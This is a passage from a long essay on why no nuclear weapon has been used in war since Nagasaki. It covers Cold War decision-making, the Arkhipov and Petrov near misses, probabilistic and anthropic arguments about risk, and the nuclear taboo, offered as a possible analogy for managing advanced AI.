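# Eighty years of nuclear non-use as evidence that dangerous technology can be managed

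## 1945 to 1991: nuclear war was expected and did not come

On 6 and 9 August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other states later built atomic bombs, and the hydrogen bomb made nuclear weapons far more destructive. Several nuclear-armed states have since fought long, bloody wars and lost some of them. No state has attacked an enemy with a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since Nagasaki.

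Some people draw hope from the absence of nuclear war. If governments could live for so long with a technology able to destroy a city in an instant, people may also be able to manage other dangerous technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence. The strength of this inference depends partly on exactly what was avoided and how much anyone wanted it to happen.

Non-use here means the absence of any nuclear attack in war since Nagasaki. Tests and threats do not count as use. *The Nuclear Taboo*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, makes the same distinction. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. First use means firing a nuclear weapon before the enemy has fired one. A government may hold back from first use against a nuclear-armed enemy because it fears for its own cities, but it needs some other reason to hold back against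 an enemy without the bomb. Wars against non-nuclear enemies are therefore the most instructive part of the record.

### The forecasts

Many informed people expected the weapons to go off. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled the British novelist C. P. Snow's 1960 warning that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their armaments. Schelling added that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Tannenwald quotes a slightly weaker claim from Snow's address of 28 December 1960, that within ten years at most some of the bombs "are going off". A single accidental nuclear explosion would have borne this out, but none occurred. The nuclear powers did not disarm either, and by the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 weapons.

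The political scientist John Mueller (2018) collects forecasts similar to Snow's in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, the world would arrive at extinction, barbarism or a single world government. As late as 1979, Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" toward strategic nuclear war. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, also cites a director of the CIA who thought that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable".

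Mueller concludes that either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or the forecasters overstated the risk, and he plainly favours the second explanation. But he gathered these forecasts to argue against alarm, so they are a poor guide to what the average expert believed. Their failure is also weaker evidence that the risk was low than it seems. Snow was wrong to call war certain, but he would have been just as wrong if the true chance of war in the 1960s had been one in three.

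Officials in the 1950s held a quieter expectation, that the bomb would become an ordinary weapon. This mattered more because they could act on it. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes several of them. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, wrote in 1958 that nuclear weapons would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them. Military history supported this expectation, since armies rarely stop using a weapon once it has proved useful.

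### Korea, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. Within weeks, American and South Korean troops had fallen back to a perimeter around the southern port of Pusan, and they seemed unable either to hold it or to escape. Schelling considers this the first time the United States might have used the bomb again. The American landing at Inchon in September turned the war around before anyone had to decide whether to use it.

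The question came up again when Chinese armies entered the war that autumn and drove the United Nations forces south. *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?* (Burr and Kimball 2015) describes how President Truman's officials debated in November whether to attack China with atomic weapons without UN approval. John Emmerson, a planner at the State Department, objected that doing so would badly damage the country's moral position, and that a second atomic attack on an Asian population would cause revulsion throughout Asia. American commanders also could not identify suitable targets.

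In December, after the Chinese had entered the war, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use the bomb, and Truman did not use it. The House of Commons thought Britain had earned a say because it had been a partner in making the weapon. Schelling describes the visit as part of the Pusan crisis, but that crisis came earlier.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was much more willing to consider using atomic weapons. On 11 February his National Security Council discussed Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that had been immune from attack since the armistice talks. The American commander in Korea reported that Communist forces had packed it with troops and supplies. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said they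 should consider using tactical atomic weapons there because the area was a good target for them. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to raise this with the allies yet. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower remarked that if the allies objected, the United States might ask them for three or more divisions instead. He then ruled out discussing weapons with them, and the Council settled for seeking their agreement to end Kaesong's immunity.

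Eisenhower returned to the subject on 31 March. He admitted that Korea offered few good tactical targets, but said the bomb would be worth using if it brought a substantial victory and a line across the narrow waist of the peninsula. Deane Malott, a civilian consultant, wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the allies feared their own countries would be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that he and Dulles completely agreed that the "tabu" around the weapons would have to end. Dulles conceded that current world opinion made an atomic attack impossible.

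The Korean War armistice was signed in July 1953. Eisenhower and Dulles later claimed that secret nuclear threats had made China agree to it, though Schelling considers it unclear whether the threats had any influence.

Korea supports the hopeful inference less than its place at the top of the list suggests. In these discussions Eisenhower treated the bomb as an option whose drawbacks were poor targets, frightened allies and hostile opinion. He never rejected it as wrong in itself, and the war ended before he had to decide whether the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Retaliation was also possible. North Korea and China had no bomb, but the Soviet Union did, and the allies feared Soviet bombs. Schelling does not recall anyone in Washington worrying much about breaking a tradition of restraint, which is unsurprising because the bomb had gone unused for only five years.

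### Dulles, Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

After the fighting in Korea ended, Dulles kept trying to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records him repeating his view on 7 October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Eisenhower was more guarded. He said the Joint Chiefs could count on nuclear weapons in a general war but should not plan on them for "minor affairs", and that nothing would upset the world so much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them. A few weeks later he nonetheless approved a policy paper under which the country would consider them "as available for use as other munitions". Another State Department memorandum shows that in December his government took suggestions for "normalizing the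 use of atomic weapons" to the British and French at a conference in Bermuda. At a closed NATO meeting the following spring, the United States took the position that the weapons had become conventional.

Schelling reads most of this as rhetoric. A government would not need to keep saying that nuclear weapons were ordinary if people already saw them that way, and it could not end other people's inhibition about using them by declaring it over.

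In 1954, Viet Minh forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. Eisenhower and Dulles considered using atomic bombs to break the siege, and officials discussed using three small ones. The historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling follows here, suggests that Dulles and Radford also wanted to make the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable. The United States did not use them, and the garrison fell in May.

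During the Taiwan Strait crisis, the United States came closer to a public commitment to use nuclear weapons. Communist China was threatening Quemoy and Matsu, small islands near its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. According to The Charlotte News (1955), Dulles told reporters on 15 March 1955 that he imagined the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons in any major military clash anywhere in the world, but he would not say whether that covered the two islands. He had suggested that small weapons could crater airfields. An adviser immediately told him that any nuclear burst at ground level, however small, would create some local fallout, according to the adviser's note for the file, the National Security Archive's *Discussion with the Secretary* (1955).

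The next day Eisenhower backed Dulles, saying he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". (Schelling dates the remark to 12 March, while *Use of Atom Weapons*, a newspaper report from that April on Papers Past, puts it on the day after Dulles's press conference.) Senator Mike Mansfield called the doctrine of limited atomic war dangerous and warned that it might lead to national suicide. He also doubted that even tactical weapons were accurate enough to hit only soldiers.

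Bundy and Schelling both read Eisenhower's remark as exhortation more than policy. Still, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, and Schelling sees why Dulles might have welcomed a chance to use it. An invasion fleet at sea, or troops on a beach with no civilians nearby, would have been about the most defensible nuclear target anyone could devise, and a strike there might have ended the taboo. If China had instead taken Taiwan without a nuclear response, that would have strengthened the taboo permanently. China did not invade, and non-use depended more on the enemy's choice here than in any other war or crisis against an opponent without the bomb.

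By the next Taiwan crisis, in 1958, Eisenhower was keeping tight control of the weapons. He conceded in a message to the British foreign secretary that with nuclear weapons "you cross a completely different line". He still said he was willing to use them if the Soviet Union overran Western Europe.

### Johnson and Vietnam

The change in official language was complete by September 1964. Barry Goldwater, running for president against Lyndon Johnson, was among those who had called for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Johnson answered that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Dulles had wanted to judge nuclear weapons by their military effect, like any others, but Johnson treated the years of non-use as a record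 that a president would have to justify breaking. Johnson was campaigning and had reason to make Goldwater look reckless, but his speech matched his administration's policy. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised against first use except after massive Chinese or Soviet attacks on American forces, and had been pressing NATO since 1962 to build up its non-nuclear forces.

There was a temptation to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam because the United States was losing a long war against an enemy that had none, and on which it dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Some of President Johnson's advisers considered the idea, but the White House never took it seriously. A CIA study warned that breaking a 20-year taboo would cause "fundamental revulsion" and that allies would condemn the United States.

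Planning for nuclear use went further under Richard Nixon. In September 1969 aides to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, drew up a plan to escalate the war that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines to China and three mountain passes on the border with Laos. Nixon dropped the escalation in early October. Burr and Kimball attribute this partly to his concern about public reaction and coming antiwar demonstrations, and partly to opposition inside his administration. He instead ordered a secret worldwide alert of American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam, but this failed. In April 1972, on a White House tape, he told Kissinger he would "rather use a nuclear bomb" than destroy the dikes on the Red River. Kissinger muttered that this would be too much. Nixon dropped the idea, but raised it on other occasions.

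### From Suez to the Persian Gulf

In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and established beachheads in Israeli-held territory. Schelling counts these as a nuclear temptation for Israel, which had the bomb when Egypt did not. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, so its cabinet's reasoning is much harder to document than Washington's. Historians can document that Kissinger put US nuclear forces on higher alert to ward off a Soviet intervention that, in Burr and Kimball's judgment, he had misperceived.

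Britain did not use nuclear weapons when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Tannenwald points out that fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain this restraint, since Argentina had no nuclear weapons. But Britain also had little temptation to use them, because it was fighting to recover islands where British subjects lived, and it won with conventional forces.

The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and lost. Schelling, who never came across any public discussion of a nuclear strike there, thinks nobody would have thought of one. The lack of public discussion is weak evidence, because the Soviet government did not deliberate in public, and a guerrilla war in the mountains offered few suitable targets for nuclear weapons. The outcome still has some value as evidence, because in the 1950s few people in the West expected Soviet leaders to accept a humiliating defeat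 without using nuclear weapons.

The United States had a stronger temptation to use nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Tannenwald notes that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in the open desert and would not have killed many civilians. Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Senior members of George H. W. Bush's administration called nuclear weapons "taboo" and "unusable", while General Colin Powell hinted at vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological arms.

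These wars should not be counted as separate tests, because leaders in the later ones knew that earlier leaders had not used the bomb. One different decision in the 1950s might have changed the whole series. Schelling asks whether Johnson's argument would have impressed Nixon if Truman had used the bomb in Korea, and whether Soviet leaders would have held back in Afghanistan if Nixon had used it in Vietnam. He answers that nobody knows. The superpowers had a more obvious motive for restraint toward each other, since each could destroy the other, but they faced dangers of another kind in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

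### The weapons that remained

The nuclear states kept building weapons throughout these decades. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

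In 1960, John F. Kennedy feared that there would be ten, 15 or 20 nuclear states within four years. There are now nine. But those nine developed the weapons, planned for their use and threatened one another with them, and Schelling argues that the weapons' real use since 1945 has been for influence. The nuclear states have refrained only from firing them in war since 1945, and that restraint is still being tested. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) lists three nuclear states in conflict with opponents that have no bomb: Russia in Ukraine, the United States with Iran, and Israel with Palestine and Lebanon. Russia has already attacked Ukraine with the conventional version of the Oreshnik, a missile built to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

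## The near misses of 1962 and 1983, and what they do to the odds

A near miss is an event in which nuclear use seems, in hindsight, to have been a real possibility, whether by decision, accident or false alarm. In the wars from Korea to the Persian Gulf, leaders had time to consider a nuclear attack and decide against it. In a near miss, the person deciding may have only minutes and may be far down the chain of command. People arguing about whether the world was lucky constantly cite two near misses, one on a Soviet submarine in October 1962 and the other in a bunker south of Moscow in September 1983. The popular versions of both stories leave out details that matter for the odds.

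### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 16 October President Kennedy saw aerial photographs of the bases under construction. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a history by James Blight and David Welch on how Kennedy's advisers disagreed. The hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the one with the least risk of nuclear war, even if it worked less well.

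Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike or an invasion, and Khrushchev held back the ships carrying weapons. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, but Kennedy did not retaliate. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his own missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba.

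Both leaders backed away deliberately, but Kennedy did not know how dangerous an invasion would have been. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Beloborodov, a Soviet commander, said that using the tactical warheads would have been "the beginning of the end".

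The Americans also did not know that four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to fire it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. On 24 October the US Navy set out a procedure for signalling submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

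On 27 October American ships tracked one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges. That night the submarine had to surface because its batteries had run down. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. When he and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed onto the conning tower, American planes were flying 20 to 30 metres overhead with their searchlights on and firing cannons past the submarine. The lights blinded Savitsky, who at first could not understand what was happening.

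Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described the next moments in a 2012 interview. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back, and calmed him. His order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signaled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and the next day it dived and escaped.

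The evidence that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo is second-hand. Ketov was not aboard, and the three B-59 officers who later confirmed the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 talk he mentioned neither the order nor his own role. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and believed he was at war. He was also angry that a journalist had published the story, so his silence is weak evidence against it.

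Retellings often go further than these accounts. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy student, describes a crew that mostly wanted to fire, with Arkhipov the only dissenter. In Ketov's version, nobody took a vote, and one man panicked for a few minutes before another talked him down.

Several more things had to happen before Savitsky's order could lead to nuclear war. The crew had to receive the order and carry it out even though the hull was intact, and the torpedo had to work. Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the loss of American ships. A single nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer would have ended the record of non-use, but it might not have led to the destruction of cities.

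### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad in 1983. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes how Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard.

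Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for a new network of early-warning satellites, when a siren went off shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer a likely explanation in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch, the sun and the Malmstrom missile base in Montana were aligned, so any high clouds over the base would have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like missile exhaust.

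Petrov had eight to ten minutes to judge the alarm, according to the interview he gave Anna Libak for *Nuclear War* (2004). He telephoned his superior at the main warning centre, who could see the same alert and told him to calm down and do his job. Petrov doubted the computer partly because his monitors did not show the trail of flame a missile leaves. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles when the Soviet Union could destroy half the American population in reply, and he reported a false alarm.

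Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that the ground radars showed no attack. That should not have reassured Petrov much that early. Forden and his co-authors estimate that radar gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites gave perhaps 30, so radar would probably not have detected real missiles before his time ran out. Petrov made a good guess, but he could not have known it was right.

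Petrov may not have prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Kelli María Korducki for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". Petrov monitored data several levels below anyone who could order a strike, and the alert went up the chain automatically. Even if everyone in the chain had believed it, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to fire.

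In 2000, Podvig and two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear what launch arrangements were in force. His later view is more specific and probably closer to the truth, but it describes what the procedure required, and Soviet leaders who had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack might not have followed it.

There were other scares besides those of 1962 and 1983. In 1960, an American radar mistook the rising moon for a missile. Exercise tapes in an American warning computer later produced a report of 2,200 Soviet missiles, which reached President Carter's national security adviser. US systems raised more false alarms in June 1980, and a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Moscow in 1995.

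### Luck or safeguards

General George Butler, who took over US Strategic Air Command in 1991, attributed the escape from the Cold War to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most. The B-59 incident is good evidence for luck. Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the brigade's four submarines, and the stairway was blocked by chance. Petrov, too, was on duty only because he was standing in for a friend.

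The same events can also show that the safeguards worked, because somebody caught each mistake. Militaries put senior officers aboard ships, and several command centres between a satellite and a launch order, because they expect junior people and machines to make mistakes.

Luck explains little of the outcome in 1983, because at least three further checks remained after Petrov. It explains more in 1962, when only the few sailors handling the torpedo on the submarine B-59 could still have stopped a launch. Both stories stayed secret until the 1990s, which suggests that there are others nobody has told. But people remember and retell the most frightening version of a near miss, so a list of near misses exaggerates how dangerous those cases were.

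### What 81 quiet years can show

The length of the record is a separate kind of evidence. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of 81 years without use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 73% | 32% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | under 2% | over 99% |

The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, which combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts. That figure covers only a war between those two countries, and the same analysis puts the risk of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year.

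The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 5% equally likely should now be about 97% confident in 1%. The record does much less to distinguish between lower risks. Someone who began by thinking 0.38% and 1% equally likely should now be only about 62% confident in 0.38%. The difference matters because, as the last column shows, nuclear use in the next century is unlikely at 0.38% a year but more likely than not at 1%.

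The risk was certainly not constant, which makes the record even harder to interpret. A one-in-four chance of nuclear use in 1962 and no risk in any other year would give a 75% chance of a clean record, almost the same as a steady risk of 0.38% a year would give. So the risk could have been high in the decade C. P. Snow warned about and low ever since.

Statistics on ordinary wars support the same conclusion. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed those with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large. Large wars began about every 6.2 years up to 1939, and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The longer gap could be due to chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The postwar pattern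 would have to last roughly another century to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard.

Clauset's result concerns battle deaths. It does not test nuclear non-use or show that nothing changed after 1945, but it does mean that people who credit the bomb with keeping the peace need evidence beyond the peace itself.

In ThePrint's *Nuclear war is still very possible and very scary*, the economist Tyler Cowen compares relying on continued nuclear peace to selling an option in which the seller takes a small fee and promises to buy an asset at a price far below today's. The price nearly always stays up and the seller keeps the fee, but eventually the market crashes and the seller is ruined. A long run of profits before the crash is almost no evidence that the business was safe. Cowen thinks the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, makes the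 mistake of treating such a run as evidence of safety, when a single nuclear war would be enough to prove the pessimists right.

The comparison is apt, but Cowen's conclusion that a nuclear exchange will come "sooner or later" holds only if the yearly risk stays above some floor. If the risk were 1% a year for a decade and then halved every decade after that, the total chance of nuclear use would never exceed about 18%. So it matters whether the risk is falling, and counting the years without nuclear use can't establish that.

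### Ten near misses at 25% each

One can estimate the danger of each near miss directly, which seems to avoid this problem, but the estimates quickly become hard to believe. If there were ten near misses, each with a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be 0.75^10, or under 6%.

In *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), an episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, Julia Galef told the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many of the famous near misses about a 25% chance each of leading to nuclear war. Together, those guesses make the absence of war look very surprising, which led her to doubt them. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest that attempts to estimate the risk are going wrong. He added that it is extremely difficult to put probabilities on past events whose outcome we already know, and that very little has been written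 on how to do it.

Galef's inference is sound but limited. If each of the ten near misses carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of surviving them all would be about 60%. Someone who had thought 5% and 25% equally plausible should now favour 5% by more than ten to one. But ten near misses that each carried a 5% chance of nuclear war would still be a terrible record. The inference also corrects only the average risk, and one near miss may have been far more dangerous than the rest. It is more useful to examine the cases one at a time, as Podvig did with Petrov's, and to estimate how likely the remaining checks were to prevent war.

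### Only survivors can count

This reasoning treats survival as ordinary evidence, but some people think it is not, because of a selection effect. If a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, almost nobody would be left to observe it. Most observers could therefore see a long record without nuclear war even if the risk was high.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* gives a simple model of this, which assumes that many worlds exist and compares how many people live in each kind. If 95% of worlds suffer a nuclear catastrophe that cuts their population by 95%, only one world in twenty escapes. But because the other worlds have so few people left, about 51% of all people live in a world that escaped, so it would not be surprising to find oneself in one.

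The essay concludes that survival does not show the risk was low, but its own numbers imply that survival is still some evidence of low risk. With no risk, everyone would live in a world that escaped nuclear war, so a clean record is about twice as likely with no risk as with a 95% risk. Without the adjustment for population, it would be twenty times as likely. The selection effect therefore weakens the evidence a great deal in this extreme case.

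*Anthropics made easy?* argues more directly that survival is evidence of safety. A safe Cold War is by definition one that people were more likely to survive. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, survival therefore raises the probability that the Cold War was safe. The argument does not establish how large the increase is, and people could also have survived a dangerous Cold War by luck.

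A more practical reply, from *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), is that an all-out war between the superpowers would have killed billions but left many people alive. The more survivors a war would have left, the less the selection effect distorts the record. The distortion almost disappears for a limited nuclear attack. If the United States had dropped three small bombs at Dien Bien Phu, or B-59 had sunk a destroyer, nearly everyone would have survived, unless every small use was bound to grow into a large one. The absence of even one such attack since Nagasaki is therefore good evidence that leaders seldom came close to ordering one, but weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would have killed most people.

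### What forecasters think

Forecasts offer another way to estimate a risk that history leaves so uncertain. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. The researchers reported the same expert and superforecaster medians in a later version, which they presented in October 2025 at a Harvard Kennedy School seminar, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

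Spread over about 21 years, these medians come to roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both are lower than any figure in the table above, partly because of the definition. A strike on a battlefield or a ship would end the record of non-use but kill far fewer than 10 million people. Nor can we tell from the record which group is closer to the truth, because 81 years without such a catastrophe would be likely under either estimate. The chance would be 82% if the risk had stayed at the experts' level and 96% if it had stayed at the superforecasters' level.

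The median respondent thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states, would halve it. But the experts gave that network only a 15% chance of being set up.

Individual estimates can also differ far more than a median shows. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie study, their answers ranged from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%, a spread of about seven orders of magnitude. In 2024, Carnegie's researchers held three workshops where 36 experts and forecasters judged how hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate.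 In one of the China scenarios, the estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

Some of that spread means little, since nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. But the participants also disagreed about how a crisis would turn nuclear, and subject experts as a group were no more or less worried than the forecasters. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival, in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. Neither group changed the other's views much.

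## 1999 to 2026: explanations of non-use and how they were tested

Any forecast of nuclear risk depends on why leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. If they feared retaliation, they had no strong reason to spare an enemy without the bomb. If they thought it wrong to use the weapon first, they had a reason for restraint in every war. If they wanted to preserve the long record of non-use, that reason may disappear once somebody breaks the record.

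### Deterrence and the wars it does not explain

Deterrence theory predicts that nuclear states will avoid nuclear attacks on each other, but not necessarily on anyone else. Schelling accepted this explanation for the superpowers. He said their restraint toward each other was "differently motivated", because the prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war look unwise in all but the worst military emergency. He added that they were never tempted by such an emergency, so deterrence was never tested where it was most likely to fail.

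Tannenwald proposed the nuclear taboo in a 1999 article and developed the idea in her 2007 book, which starts from cases that deterrence explains badly. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a monopoly on the bomb or an overwhelming lead, but did not use it. It also used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, Afghanistan or two wars against Iraq. The threat of a nuclear reply did not stop weaker states from attacking nuclear ones, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire the bomb but gave up the idea, even though no American guarantee protected them.

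A defender of deterrence can reply that the stakes in these wars were too small. No British government would have destroyed Buenos Aires over the Falklands, and Argentina's rulers could count on that. This is surely right, but it is a different explanation from fear of retaliation. It also does not explain why a nuclear attack seemed so disproportionate when British and American bombers had burned whole cities a generation earlier.

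### The taboo

Tannenwald distinguishes the nuclear taboo, which is a belief about nuclear use, from non-use itself. A government that rules out nuclear use despite having a good target may be obeying the taboo, but one that refrains only because it can't find a good target is not.

The belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong barely existed in 1945. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. But Tannenwald finds early signs of the belief in Truman, who halted further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the military. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category that included atomic bombs, poison gas and germs but not ordinary explosives.

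Protesters and governments without the bomb then pushed the idea further, against American resistance. In 1950, 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to prohibit nuclear weapons. A communist-led organisation had started the petition, and the Soviet Union stood to gain from discrediting weapons that the United States had more of. Tannenwald acknowledges this, and describes four ways the taboo grew: public pressure, power politics, the consciences of individual leaders, and the habit that forms with repeated restraint. After the Cuban missile crisis, governments increasingly wrote the taboo into their policies and treaties.

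A president who wants to use the bomb must expect to defend the decision to allies, to the United Nations and at home, and each new agreement on nuclear weapons makes that harder. In time officials stop proposing nuclear use because they no longer think of it as something their country does. The taboo against nuclear use can also restrain a leader who does not share it, as long as others do. Eisenhower and Dulles complained about the taboo because it limited their options, and their complaints are better evidence that it existed than praise from its supporters would be.

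Tannenwald thinks no explanation of non-use is complete without the taboo, but she does not claim that it explains most of the record, and she leaves room for luck. She also admits that the taboo is unusual because it lets states own nuclear weapons and prepare to use them. No treaty that binds the nuclear powers bans every use. In 1996 the World Court could not decide whether use would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake.

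### A line that size does not blur

Schelling often used the word "taboo" too, but he explained restraint differently. In his account, convention sets nuclear weapons apart from other weapons, much as it fixes a border. People keep to the line because everyone recognizes it and there is no clear place to stop after crossing it.

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons therefore doesn't depend on size. By about 1960 the United States could build nuclear weapons with less explosive force than the largest conventional bombs. Judged only by their effects, these were like conventional bombs, and some military planners thought they should be treated that way. Opponents compared using a small nuclear weapon to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. They made the same argument against the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings.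 They said leaders would be more tempted to use it because it seemed less terrible, and that using it would blur the line.

Schelling describes a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. He saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they thought that even nuclear explosions for a good purpose were bad and should continue to be seen as bad.

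Schelling's explanation also depends on time. When President Johnson spoke in 1964 of 19 years without nuclear use, Schelling took him to be describing an investment that any nuclear attack would throw away. If so, restraint should get stronger as the record gets longer, and a single small attack could do enormous damage to it. Schelling was unsure about the damage, however, and thought a new attack might instead revive the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the convention.

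Schelling's best evidence is Soviet spending. Throughout the 1960s, the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it paid for aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. That capability would have been useless in a war that was certain to go nuclear. Schelling concluded that the Soviet Union tacitly recognised the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

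### The case without a taboo

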